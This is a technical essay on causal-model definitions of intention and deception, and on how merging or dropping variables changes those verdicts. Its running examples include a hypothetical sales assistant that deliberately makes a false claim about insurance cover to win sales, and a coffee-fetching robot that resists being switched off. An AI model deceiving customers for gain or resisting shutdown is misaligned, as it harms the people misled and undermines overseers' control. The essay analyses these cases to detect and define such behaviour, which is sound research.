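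The choice of settings matters when the outcome depends on chance. In the version where A = D × E and the customer can afford the product (E = 1) with probability 0.8, the promotional message has an expected utility of 7. If we guarantee the purchase whenever E = 1, the plain message has a higher expected utility, 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the assistant intends the purchase. When E = 0, the customer does not buy under either policy. A guarantee in those settings would change nothing, and the third condition excludes them.

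If we apply the third condition literally, it also has the odd consequence that intention can depend on a variable that has no effect on the assistant's utility. Suppose the customer has insurance to cancel, F = 1, with probability 0.9, independently of whether they can afford the product. Then E and F are both 1 with probability 0.72, and guaranteeing the purchase in that setting alone gives the plain message 7.2, which already exceeds 7. The setting in which the customer can afford the product but has no insurance has a probability of only 0.08, and no minimal choice includes it. The assistant therefore intends the purchases of insured customers but not those of uninsured ones. If we left I and F out of the model, it would intend every purchase that it causes.

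### What the later definition corrects

Ward and colleagues object to the requirement that an intended value be the best possible one. In a variant of their recommender example, the user sometimes falls asleep with the app still running. This is the best outcome for the system, but the system cannot influence it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends only this outcome, even though it chose its content to produce ordinary watching. Under the new definition, the system intends ordinary watching. The third condition excludes the settings in which the user is asleep, because the user then "watches" under every policy.

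Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of this problem. They say that people who buy a lottery ticket hope to win the top prize but hardly intend to, and that for hopes it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes. That would include ordinary watching but would not exclude the sleeping user. Neither objection affects the first step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent who intends to affect a variable in their sense intentionally causes its outcome in at least one setting.

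They also prove that the agent's decision is an actual cause of everything it intentionally causes, according to the model that represents the agent's beliefs. Because the model represents beliefs, a man who runs over a pedestrian without recognising his uncle does not count as intentionally running over his uncle. They also show that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if a directed path leads from the decision through O to a utility, and for any graph with such a path, there are some equations under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of O. The graph of the sale is therefore enough to show that the cancellation is unintended. However, a path doesn't prove intention, as the death of the man on the side track shows.

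### Inferring intention from behaviour

An outside observer may not know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that needs only a *policy oracle*, a function from each intervention on the model to the policy the agent would then follow. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee the outcome, again with minimal sets of variables and settings. A sales assistant that always maximises utility would switch to the plain message if the purchase were guaranteed, but would keep sending the promotional one if only the cancellation were guaranteed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly describes intention in terms of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway. It then applies the idea to the design of an algorithm, where the relevant reasons are those for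 the algorithm's structure.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the original one under two assumptions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every intervention, and it must choose π over the alternative π̂ only if π gives strictly higher utility.

In one direction, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when we guarantee some outcomes. The guarantee does not affect the utility of π, because it only fixes values that π would have produced. Since the agent is optimal, π̂ must then be at least as good as π, as the original definition requires. In the other direction, suppose the guarantee makes π̂ at least as good as π. If π̂ is strictly better, an optimal agent abandons π. If the two tie, the second assumption ensures that it switches.

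Without a cost for the promotional message, the sale would contain such a tie, because the promotional message and the plain one with the purchase guaranteed would both give 10. The assistant would intend the purchase under the original definition, but an optimal assistant might keep sending the promotional message out of indifference. The second assumption excludes this by treating the plain message as a default. That assumption can't hold for every pair of policies, because an agent with two equally good options still has to pick one.

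The proof compares utilities and does not cover minimal sets, which matter when there are more than two policies. If we guarantee the 5 schools, an optimal philanthropist switches to the second programme, so he does not behaviourally intend the clinics. Under the original definition, he does intend the clinics if we choose doing nothing as π̂ and check minimality only against that alternative. The two definitions agree here only if the reference set contains every other policy and we check minimality against all of them together, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do.

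Robust optimality is the most demanding assumption. Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to game-playing agents and GPT-4, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models satisfy this assumption. The observer must also describe the environment with the same causal model as the agent, so even the behavioural definition requires a choice of variables.

### Where the list of variables enters

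The left side of the inequality, E_π(U), depends only on the policy and its utility. A change of variables that preserves the policies and their utilities therefore can't affect this value, which stays at 9 in the sale, or change which policy is optimal. Such a change can alter a verdict of intention only through the parts of the definition that refer to the list of variables.

The outcome must be the value of a listed variable. "The customer cancels" is I = 1 in the fine model, and a model without I could express it only in some other way, if at all. The set Y also contains whole variables, so we can guarantee the purchase without the cancellation only because A and I are separate.

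Minimality compares Y with its subsets, so it depends on how finely the list divides the outcomes. The pair {A, I} fails because the smaller set {A} suffices. A set with only one variable can't fail this way, because it has no smaller non-empty subset. A finer list also takes longer to check, since even ten outcomes form 1,023 non-empty sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the general problem to be intractable unless the relevant sets are small.

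The settings depend on which exogenous variables the model includes, as the case of the uninsured customers shows, and the alternative policies depend on which variables the agent observes. The instrumental control incentive has no minimality condition, but its formula still takes a variable X and sets all of it at once.

The right side of the inequality also requires utilities for states that no policy produces. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* notes that the utility function must cover all possible settings of the variables, and raises the question of whether it then implicitly encodes causal information. In the sale, the purchase counts as intended because a plain message followed by a purchase has a utility of 10. In that state the customer buys and keeps the insurance, an outcome that the two-valued version of R cannot represent.

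## How exact coarse-graining creates and erases an intended outcome

An exact abstraction can change which outcomes an agent intends, even if it loses no information about the system. The effect depends on whether the modeller leaves out variables, merges variables or merges values. No published theorem seems to cover these cases, but short calculations settle them if the agent has only two policies and nothing is random.

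In that setting, the definition of intention becomes a statement about sets of outcomes. A set is *sufficient* if guaranteeing all its outcomes would make the policy the agent rejected at least as good as the one it chose, and a sufficient set is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to some minimal sufficient set. In the sale, the purchase forms a minimal sufficient set by itself, and the cancellation belongs to none.

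Ward and colleagues formally allow these sets to also contain the decision and the utility. Guaranteeing either one always makes the rejected policy as good as the chosen one, so an agent with a strict preference trivially intends both in every model. From here on, "outcome" therefore refers only to the other variables.

### Leaving out an outcome

Leaving out a variable can erase an intention but cannot create one. We leave out a variable by substituting its equation wherever it appears, so interventions on the remaining variables affect utility as they did before. A set of remaining outcomes is therefore sufficient in the smaller model exactly when it is sufficient in the larger one. If a sufficient set is minimal in the smaller model, none of its proper subsets is sufficient there. Those subsets also contain only remaining variables, so none of them is sufficient in the larger model either,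 and the set is minimal there too. The agent therefore intends in the larger model everything it intends in the smaller one.

The converse fails because a minimal set can contain the variable we left out. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, wants to look good to her friends and values the tax deduction. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter. The example has no numbers, but we can supply some. Let H, G, T and N stand for the help, her good reputation, the tax deduction and the newsletter. Each equals 1 if she donates (D = 1) and 0 otherwise, and her utility is:

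U = 4H + 4G + 4T − 3D

Donating gives Alice 12 − 3 = 9. If she keeps the money, one guaranteed benefit gives her 4, two give 8 and all three give 12. Only all three together reach 9, so she intends all three. The newsletter adds nothing to any set of benefits, so it is a side-effect.

If we leave out T, the utility becomes 4H + 4G + D, since T = D. Donating still gives 9, but keeping the money with both remaining benefits guaranteed gives only 8. No set is sufficient any more, so Alice no longer intends to help people or to look good, although H and G are still in the model with their old equations. In the smaller model, the value of the tax deduction is a direct reward for donating, so no guaranteed outcome can supply it.

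Leaving out a variable is less likely to change the verdict when the outcomes cause one another. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetches coffee by acquiring beans, operating an espresso machine and resisting being switched off. Suppose each step causes the next, the coffee adds 10 to the robot's utility and acting subtracts 1, so the robot gets 9 if it acts. If we guarantee any one step, the later ones follow, and the robot gets 10 without acting. Each step is therefore a minimal sufficient set by itself, and we can leave out the espresso machine without affecting the verdict on the beans.

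In general, leaving out a variable is harmless if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The graphical criterion for intention implies that a variable belongs to no such set if it does not lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, as is the case for both the cancellation and the newsletter.

Verdicts of incentive are more robust. An instrumental control incentive is defined for one variable at a time, and the substitution doesn't change the utilities used in the definition, so leaving out other outcomes never changes the verdict on a variable that remains. In the model without T, if Alice donates but we set H to the value it would have had if she hadn't, her utility falls from 9 to 5. She still has an incentive to control whether people get help, though she no longer intends to help them.

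Even when the model includes chance, leaving out a variable can't create an intention if we keep every exogenous variable, because minimality then compares the same settings. Leaving out exogenous variables as well can create one. In the case of the uninsured customers, the assistant intends their purchases only if we leave out both the cancellation and its exogenous variable.

### Merging a reason with a side-effect

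Merging variables can create an intention even when the merged variable keeps every combination of the original values. Let R be the pair (A, I) in the sale. If we guarantee R = (1, 1), the plain message gives 10, more than the 9 from the promotional one. We can't guarantee only part of R, so the assistant intends that the customer buys and cancels.

Ward and colleagues' definition also applies to sets of outcomes, so we can ask whether, in the fine model, the assistant intends the purchase and the cancellation together. It does not, because no minimal sufficient set contains both. Coarse-graining therefore changes the verdict on the same event from not intended to intended.

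The arrow from R to U in the coarse model reflects a real effect in the fine model, that of the purchase on the utility, as the result of Kerkhove and colleagues requires. The requirement that an agent's decision be an actual cause of whatever the agent intends doesn't prevent the change in verdict, because the promotional message does cause the cancellation. The verdict changes only because the coarse model lacks the smaller set that made the cancellation unnecessary.

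The looping trolley problem has the same structure. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner drop the variable for the hit and let the death itself stop the trolley, the agent does intend the death. That intention comes from letting the death stop the trolley, not from leaving out the variable. If we instead remove the hit by substitution, the death and the rescue both depend directly on the lever. Guaranteeing the death then doesn't save the five, so doing nothing gives −6 and the agent still does not intend the death.

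Their revised model instead corresponds to merging the hit and the death into one variable with two values, "hit and killed" and "neither". The map is partial, because it has no coarse value for a man who survives the hit. Geiger and colleagues allow partial maps, while Beckers and Halpern do not. The merger creates the intention to kill, because if we guarantee "hit and killed", the trolley stops and doing nothing gives −1, the same as pulling the lever.

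Something similar can happen with a trained system. In the standard levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so reaching the end and getting the coin occur together. Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment by Langosco and co-authors, who placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels. The agent ignored it and continued to the end. By the behavioural definition, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route. A model with only one variable for "finishes the level with the coin" could not represent the intervention that revealed this difference.

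### Merging a reason with a cost

Merging can also erase an intention. Suppose the promotional message causes a complaint as well as a purchase. Let B = D be the complaint, and leave the insurance aside. The complaint costs the assistant 9, and sending the plain message costs 0.5:

U = 10A − 9B − 0.5(1 − D)

The promotional message gives 10 − 9 = 1 and the plain one gives −0.5, so the assistant sends the promotional message.

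| Guaranteed with the plain message | Utility | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | No |
| The purchase | 9.5 | Yes |
| The complaint | −9.5 | No |
| Both | 0.5 | No |

With separate variables, the assistant intends the purchase. If we merge A and B into one variable, we can guarantee either nothing or both the purchase and the complaint, and neither is sufficient. Guaranteeing both gives the plain message the benefit of a purchase but also the harm of a complaint, which the assistant accepted only to get the sale. In the coarse model, the assistant therefore intends no outcome.

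Merging two variables can also change the verdict on a third variable, which means the same thing in both models. This avoids an objection one could raise to the earlier examples, that they use two different standards. If intending R means intending at least part of it, the coarse verdict on the insurance is correct, because the assistant does intend the purchase. If it means intending all of it together, the coarse verdict on the complaint is correct, because the assistant never intended the complaint.

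To see how coarse-graining can create an intended outcome, suppose the promotional message also brings a voucher, V = D, which cancels the loss from any complaint. Let the utility be 10A − 9B + 9BV − D. The promotional message gives 10 − 9 + 9 − 1 = 9. With the purchase guaranteed, the plain message gives 10, so the purchase alone is a minimal sufficient set. It is the only one, so the assistant does not intend the customer to get the voucher. Now suppose we merge the purchase with the complaint. With this pair guaranteed, the plain message gives only 1, because there is no voucher to offset the complaint. It gives 0 with only the voucher guaranteed, and 10 with both the pair and the voucher guaranteed. The voucher now belongs to a minimal sufficient set, so the assistant intends it.

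For erasure, suppose Alice's only cost of donating is that the newsletter annoys her, and that refusing to donate is slightly awkward:

U = 4H + 4G + 4T − 3N − 0.5(1 − D)

Donating still gives 9. Refusing gives 7.5 with any two benefits guaranteed and 11.5 with all three, so Alice intends all three. If the charity sends the newsletter together with the tax receipt, we might merge T and N into "post from the charity". Refusing with the help, the reputation and the post guaranteed then gives 12 − 3 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is less than the 9 from donating. Alice no longer intends to help people, because we chose to merge T and N.

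### Incentives under merging

Merging variables can create and erase incentives as well. In the following cases, the decision D is 0 or 1, and A = D.

| Remaining equations | A and B separate | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 − D, U = A + B | Incentive on each | No incentive |
| B = D, U = 1 if A or B is 1, otherwise 0 | No incentive on either | Incentive |
| B does not depend on D, U = B | No incentive on either | No incentive, despite a path |

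If B = 1 − D and U = A + B, both decisions give a utility of 1. If the agent chooses D = 1 and we set A to the value it would have under D = 0, the utility falls to 0. If the agent chooses D = 0 and we set A to 1, the utility rises to 2. Changing B in the same way also changes the utility, so the agent has an incentive on each variable. Setting the merged pair to the value it would have under the other decision changes A and B in opposite directions, so the utility stays at 1. The verdicts are the same if D = 1 lowers the utility by 0.1, so that the agent strictly prefers D = 0.

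If B = D and either outcome is enough for a utility of 1, the agent chooses D = 1. Setting only A or only B to 0 leaves the utility at 1, so the agent has no incentive on either one. Setting the pair to (0, 0) reduces the utility to 0, so merging A and B into one variable creates an incentive. When the variables are separate, the agent still intends each outcome, because guaranteeing either one would make D = 0 just as good. An agent can therefore intend an outcome on which it has no incentive. The reverse is also possible, since someone who pulls the lever in the trolley problem has an incentive on a death they don't intend.

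The remaining case, in which D affects only A and U depends only on B, matters for designers who look only at graphs. No path leads from the decision through either variable to the utility. Merging A and B creates one, although the agent has no incentive. This could happen with the redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues, whose reward depends on the user's original preferences and not on current opinions. Suppose the system observes neither, and a diagram combines them into one variable, "what the user thinks". The posts affect this variable and the reward depends on it, so the path that the redesign removed reappears.

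A merged graph can thus produce a false positive, but it doesn't hide a path, because any path through A in the original graph becomes a path through the merged variable. This is true even when B = 1 − D and U = A + B. The merged model then has no incentive under the definition, but the graph still admits one.

### Merging values

Merging the values of an outcome variable preserves the verdict on that variable but changes the description of what the agent intended. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that every constructive abstraction satisfies the abstract invariance condition, so merged values have the same effects on the other variables. Guaranteeing a merged value therefore gives the rejected policy the same utility as guaranteeing the original value, so the same sets remain sufficient and the same ones remain minimal.

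Suppose the purchase variable has the values "no purchase", "pays in full" and "buys on credit", and the assistant earns 10 from either purchase. The promotional message leads the customer to buy on credit. In this model, the assistant intends the customer to buy on credit, because a guarantee fixes the exact value that the chosen policy produces. If we merge the two kinds of purchase into one value, the assistant intends the customer to buy.

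The coarser description seems better here, because the assistant had no interest in how the customer paid. Geiger and colleagues connect value merging with an example from Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at scarlet. Saying that the assistant intended to buy on credit is misleading in the same way. But merging the values also removes the customer's debt from the model, so an auditor who cares about the debt would do better to give it its own variable, which makes it a side-effect.

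Value merging can also undo a misleading variable merge. If we merge the four values of R into "buys" and "does not buy", the assistant intends that the customer buys, and the description no longer includes the insurance.

Merging too many values breaks the abstraction instead of changing the verdict. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2. If we merge the two values of X, the coarse model no longer determines Y, so it isn't an exact abstraction. Merging "buys" and "does not buy" would likewise leave the assistant's utility undetermined.

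### Merging or dropping the agent's options

Merging values of the decision itself gives the agent fewer alternative policies, which can improve a verdict. Suppose the assistant has two wordings of the promotional message with identical effects, and it sends one. The other wording also gives 9 with nothing guaranteed. So if we check minimality against all alternatives together, the empty set is already sufficient, and the assistant does not intend the purchase. Merging the two wordings removes this spurious alternative, so the assistant intends the purchase again.

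The same operation can remove an alternative that matters. Suppose the assistant could send the discount without the false statement, for the same utility. The two versions of the message affect the insurance differently, so an exact map cannot merge them while the model contains I. Once we leave out I, the two versions have the same effects on everything that remains, so we can merge them. Each step is exact, but the final model cannot represent sending the discount without the false statement, so we cannot use it to ask why the assistant included that statement.

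A partial map can also drop an option. Suppose the coarse model of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's philanthropist has no value for his second programme. His only alternative to the first programme is then to do nothing, so the map creates an intention to fund clinics.

### The problem of closeness

Ethicists have debated a version of this problem for decades. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even if causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. FitzPatrick (2006) observes in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that many people use this distinction to separate terrorist acts from certain acts of war. In a standard pair of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber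 attacks a military target and foresees that just as many civilians will die.

The terror bomber could reply that his plan only requires the civilians to appear dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths would be a side-effect. This is the problem of closeness, which *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz, 2023) traces to the philosopher Philippa Foot. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp) opens with a Talmudic saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then disclaim responsibility for its death. *The Closeness Problem* (Stuchlik, 2021) explains that the objection arises because intentions seem so fine-grained that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm.

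The bomber's defence requires separate variables for the civilians' apparent and actual deaths. Guaranteeing the appearance alone would remove his reason to bomb, so he does not intend the actual deaths. If we merge the two variables, he does. Most people would accept this merger and reject the one that makes the sales assistant intend the loss of insurance. Both mergers can be exact, so we cannot use exactness to decide which one to accept.

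One reply is to supplement the doctrine with a criterion for when a harm is too close to the means to be incidental. In a causal model, this would be a rule for when to merge variables. Stuchlik notes that such a criterion has proved extremely difficult to specify. We might try merging two outcomes whenever no feasible action could produce one without the other. That rule keeps the purchase and the cancellation separate, because a relative can buy the product, and it merges a chicken's beheading with its death. But a sufficiently elaborate hoax could make civilians appear dead without killing them, so the rule would also keep the terror bomber's two variables separate, although his is the main case it was meant to cover.

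Warren Quinn's reply avoids the question of whether the agent intends the harm itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Quinn distinguishes direct from indirect agency. Agency is direct when harm comes to the victims at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further its purpose through their involvement. One way to test for this in a causal model is to check whether the harm is an effect of an intended outcome that involves the victim. In the looping trolley problem, the agent intends the hit and the hit causes the death, so the agency is direct even though the agent does not intend the death. In the sale, the purchase does not cause the loss of cover, so the agency is indirect. These answers fit common intuitions without merging any variables.

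The broader category also includes some acts that seem permissible, such as a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to protect others, because he directly involves himself in the plan. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else pushed the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that person intended the harm as a means. By the same reasoning, the soldier who jumps intends the harm to himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that such cases cast doubt on whether double effect explains why heroic sacrifice is permissible.

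Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that what someone intends depends on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, not on foresight or any metaphysics of closeness. On this view, language users would settle which variables belong together. Cutting off a chicken's head counts as killing it, but sending someone a discount doesn't ordinarily count as cancelling their insurance.

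However, ordinary descriptions are not morally neutral. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a person who diverts a trolley onto a worker to save either five people or a rare wildflower. We may be tempted to say the person intends the worker's death only in the wildflower case, although the causal structure is the same in both. If we choose variables by what sounds natural, disapproval of an AI system's behaviour could influence the verdict we then use to justify that disapproval.

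The encyclopedia reports no clear resolution of the closeness problem, and the philosophical debate covers only half of the difficulty in causal models. Philosophers usually worry that overly fine descriptions let agents avoid responsibility for harm, which coarser descriptions are supposed to prevent. The complaint example shows that a coarser description can instead leave the agent with no intended outcomes.

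### When the verdict survives

An exact map preserves every verdict of intention if three conditions hold. First, the map is a constructive abstraction, so each coarse outcome variable has its own cluster of fine variables. Second, the coarse model keeps the agent's two policies and its utility. Third, every minimal sufficient set in the fine model consists of whole clusters.

The proof uses the consistency equation, which implies that guaranteeing some coarse outcomes has the same effect on utility as guaranteeing every fine outcome in their clusters. A minimal sufficient set in the coarse model therefore corresponds to a sufficient fine set, which contains a minimal one. By assumption, that minimal fine set consists of whole clusters, so it corresponds to a sufficient coarse set. This coarse set is contained in the original one, which was minimal, so the two are equal. Conversely, a minimal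 fine set made of whole clusters stays minimal in the coarse model, which has fewer subsets to compare it with. The minimal sets are therefore the same in both models.

Under this condition, we can merge Alice's three benefits into one variable, because her only minimal set contains all of them. We can't merge the purchase with the cancellation or leave out the tax deduction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The coffee robot's beans and its espresso machine are each a minimal set by themselves, but if we merge them, the robot intends the merged outcome, just as it intended both parts before the merge.

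Checking the condition requires the fine verdicts, but we can avoid needing them by using the graph. Every outcome in a minimal sufficient set lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility. If we keep each outcome on such a path as a separate variable, we can drop the other outcomes or merge them with one another without changing any verdict on the outcomes we kept.

A weaker rule, which allows each cluster at most one outcome on such a path, permits more simplification. The other outcomes in the cluster are either unaffected by the policy or irrelevant to the utility, so guaranteeing them changes nothing. The coarse model then correctly shows whether the agent intends something in the cluster, but not which part. The sale with R satisfies this rule, so we can conclude that the assistant intends something about the customer's reaction. The rule also preserves incentives on the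 same reading. The examples with the complaint, the voucher and the annoying newsletter break the rule because each merges two outcomes that lie on paths to the utility.

Both rules assume that the coarse model keeps the agent's observations and options, but the utilities can change in limited ways. Without chance, any change that preserves their order is harmless, because the definition of intention depends only on which of two utilities is larger. With chance, the definition compares expected utilities, so in general it is only safe to multiply all utilities by the same positive number or add the same constant to them.

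If we leave out a random common cause of two outcomes, they share a source of exogenous randomness. Ward and colleagues prove their graphical criterion only for models in which every variable has its own exogenous parent, so the criterion might no longer apply. A modeller can avoid this by keeping the common cause as a variable. Even then, the criterion allows little simplification in a densely connected system such as a neural network, where almost every variable lies on some path from the decision to the utility.

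## Belief and deception under a change of variables

Deception involves an intention, so a map that creates or erases an intended outcome can also create or erase a deception. It also involves the beliefs of both parties, which depend on the choice of variables in ways of their own. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from the philosopher Thomas Carson's account, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself. They translate this into a causal game with a signaller S and a target T. S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

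1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

A proposition here is a statement about the values of variables, such as "the product covers water damage". The notion of intention is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, extended to several agents.

### A behavioural test of belief

To test whether an agent believes φ, we compare its actual decision with its decisions in a modified game, where it observes whether φ is true before it decides. The agent believes φ if it acts as it would on observing that φ is true, and would act differently on observing that φ is false. Without the second requirement, someone who always carries an umbrella would count as believing that it will rain. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli chose a behavioural test to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds.

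Their main example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

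In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets a utility of 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack. The target learns nothing from a signaller that always defends, so it does best not to attack, which gives it an expected utility of 0.9.

Let φ be "the signaller is strong". A target that could observe φ would attack only weak signallers. In the actual game, the target doesn't attack, just as if it had observed that φ is true, so it believes φ. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false. The signaller defends whether or not φ is true, so it doesn't believe φ.

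To test for intention, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses the honest policy as the alternative: defending when strong and retreating when weak. Always defending gives the signaller 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If we guarantee that the target doesn't attack, the honest policy gives 3, which is more than 2.9, so the signaller intends the target not to attack. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold, so it deceives the target about its strength.

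Oddly, this test implies that strong signallers don't believe they are strong, even though they can see that they are, because they would defend either way. So "does not believe" in the third condition covers both a signaller that knows φ is false and one whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether φ is true.

Two further cases show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the message and the other crew forms a false belief. The signaller wanted to influence the crew's course but not to bring about the course they took, so the intention condition is not met. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also says that the intention condition excludes accidental misleading. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire intends the player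 to accept the call, and the player's belief is false. But the umpire would have called the ball out if they had observed that it was out, so they believe the call and are not deceiving the player.

The intention condition mentions the target's decision but not its belief. This makes no difference in the war game, because the target makes only one decision and that decision reveals its belief. The customer in the sales example, however, makes two decisions.

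### One customer, two decisions

To test the customer's belief, we need a variable for the truth and a utility for the customer. Let C be 1 if the product covers water damage and 0 otherwise, and suppose that 80% of the company's products cover it. The assistant knows which ones do, but it claims in its promotional message that all of them do. The customer gets a utility of 3 from buying with the discount and −2 from buying without it. Cancelling their old insurance is worth 1 if they have bought a product that covers water damage and −3 otherwise.

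After a promotional message, the customer does best to buy and cancel. This is worth 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.2 on average, compared with 3 for buying and keeping the insurance. After a plain message, the customer does best to do neither. These choices give the familiar equations A = D and I = D.

Now suppose the customer observes C and receives the promotional message. If the customer knows that the product has cover, they buy it and cancel their insurance. If they know that it has none, they still buy it because of the discount, but keep their insurance. The belief in cover therefore shows only in the insurance decision.

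The assistant gets 9 by always sending the promotional message. An honest policy, which sends the plain message when there is no cover, gets 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If the purchase is guaranteed, the honest policy gets 7.2 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2, which is more than 9. If only the cancellation is guaranteed, it still gets 7.2. So the assistant intends the purchase and not the cancellation, as before. If we merge the two decisions into R, the assistant intends that the customer buys and cancels.

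| | Purchase | Insurance | Both as one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant intends the customer's choice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice if the customer knows there is cover | Buy | Cancel | Buy and cancel |
| Choice if the customer knows there is none | Buy | Keep | Buy and keep |
| Belief in cover shows in the choice | No | Yes | Yes |

The assistant doesn't believe that every product has cover, since it sends the same message whether or not they all do. When the decisions are merged into one, all three conditions for deception hold whenever the product has no cover, so the assistant deceives the customer.

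With two separate decisions, the verdict depends on how we extend a definition written for one decision. On a *same-decision* reading, the signaller must intend a decision that reflects the target's false belief. Neither the purchase nor the insurance qualifies, so there is no deception until we merge the two decisions. On an *any-decision* reading, the signaller must intend some decision and the false belief must be reflected in some decision, but the two can differ, so there is deception in both models.

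The any-decision reading survives this merger but again counts accidental misleading as deception. Suppose the assistant sends an accurate message and a fault in the customer's email program garbles the sentence about cover. The assistant intends the purchase, the customer cancels the insurance because of a false belief, and the assistant doesn't share that belief. All three conditions would hold, although the misleading is accidental, as in the submarine case. The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also supports the same-decision reading. It defines an incentive to deceive a target that may have several decisions, and requires a single decision to meet all the conditions.

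Merging A and I preserves what each agent can do and what it gets. Game theorists would routinely treat two simultaneous choices by one player as a single choice between four options. The merger even satisfies the weaker of the two graphical rules for intention, but that rule doesn't determine which part of the customer's reaction the assistant intends. To judge deception, we need to know whether the assistant intends the part that depends on the false belief.

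### Full, partial or no cover

Merging the values of a fact can erase a deception. To avoid the problem of two decisions, suppose the company now sells its product only as a replacement for the old insurance, so the customer decides only whether to switch. Cover is full for 80% of products, partial for 10% and absent for 10%. Switching is worth 1 to the customer if the cover is full and −3 otherwise. The assistant gains 10 if the customer switches and loses 1 if it sends a message claiming full cover. It sends this message for every product, and the customer switches if and only if they receive it.

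Suppose the cover is in fact "partial". The customer would switch if they knew that the cover was full, and stay if they knew that it wasn't. They switch, so they falsely believe that it is full. The assistant claims that the cover is full whether or not it is, so it doesn't believe the claim. By the same arithmetic as for the purchase, it also intends the customer to switch, and therefore deceives them.

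If the company's records show only whether a product has "some" cover or "none", the statement "the cover is full" no longer corresponds to any set of values. The nearest available proposition is "there is some cover". A customer who knew only this would switch, because the average value of switching would be (0.8 × 1 − 0.1 × 3) / 0.9, or about 0.56. A customer who knew that there was none would stay. So the customer believes that there is some cover. This belief is true for the 10% of products with partial cover, so the deception disappears for them, but it remains for the 10% with none.

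The map from three values to two is not exact if the model includes the customer's utility. A customer who switches to a product with "some" cover gets 1 or −3 depending on a distinction that is missing from the coarse model, so no equation in that model can give the utility. But the company may have no record of what a switch is worth to the customer. If we leave out the customer's utility and treat both policies as fixed equations, the remaining variables are the cover, the message, the switch and the assistant's utility. The assistant always sends the same message, the customer responds only to the message, and the assistant's utility depends only on the message and the switch. No equation contains the cover, so we can merge its values in any way, or drop it altogether, and the abstraction remains exact.

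Keeping the customer's utility protects the verdicts that matter to the customer, but not every verdict. An exact map that keeps this utility can merge "full" and "partial" only if each choice is worth the same to the customer under both. Suppose partial cover is good enough, so that switching is worth 1 under partial cover as well as full. A customer who learned only that the cover wasn't full would stay, since switching would be worth (0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 3) / 0.2 = −1 on average. The customer therefore falsely believes that the cover is full when it is partial, and an exact map can erase this false belief. But a customer who knew the exact cover would have switched anyway.

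### The modified game also needs an exact map

The partial-cover example fails because the behavioural test uses a modified game that is never played. This game adds an arrow from the cover to the customer's decision, and the customer then chooses a new policy. A map that is exact for the actual game, which lacks this arrow, can discard the cover. The coarse model then has no variable from which the new arrow can start. We have to check exactness separately for each modified game that the definition uses.

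Adding an observation is an intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) shows that any intervention on a causal game decomposes into four basic operations, and it allows some agents to know about an intervention when they choose their policies while others don't. The belief test is most naturally read as an intervention that the target knows about and the signaller doesn't. If a weak signaller in the war game knew that the target could see its type, it would expect an attack whatever it did, and would retreat to gain 1. The test would then compare the target's actual decision with its response to a different signal.

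Beckers and Halpern's consistency equation compares models whose equations are already specified, so it does not require an agent to choose the same new policy in both. The extended notion of Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, which also covers policies, comes closer to requiring this.

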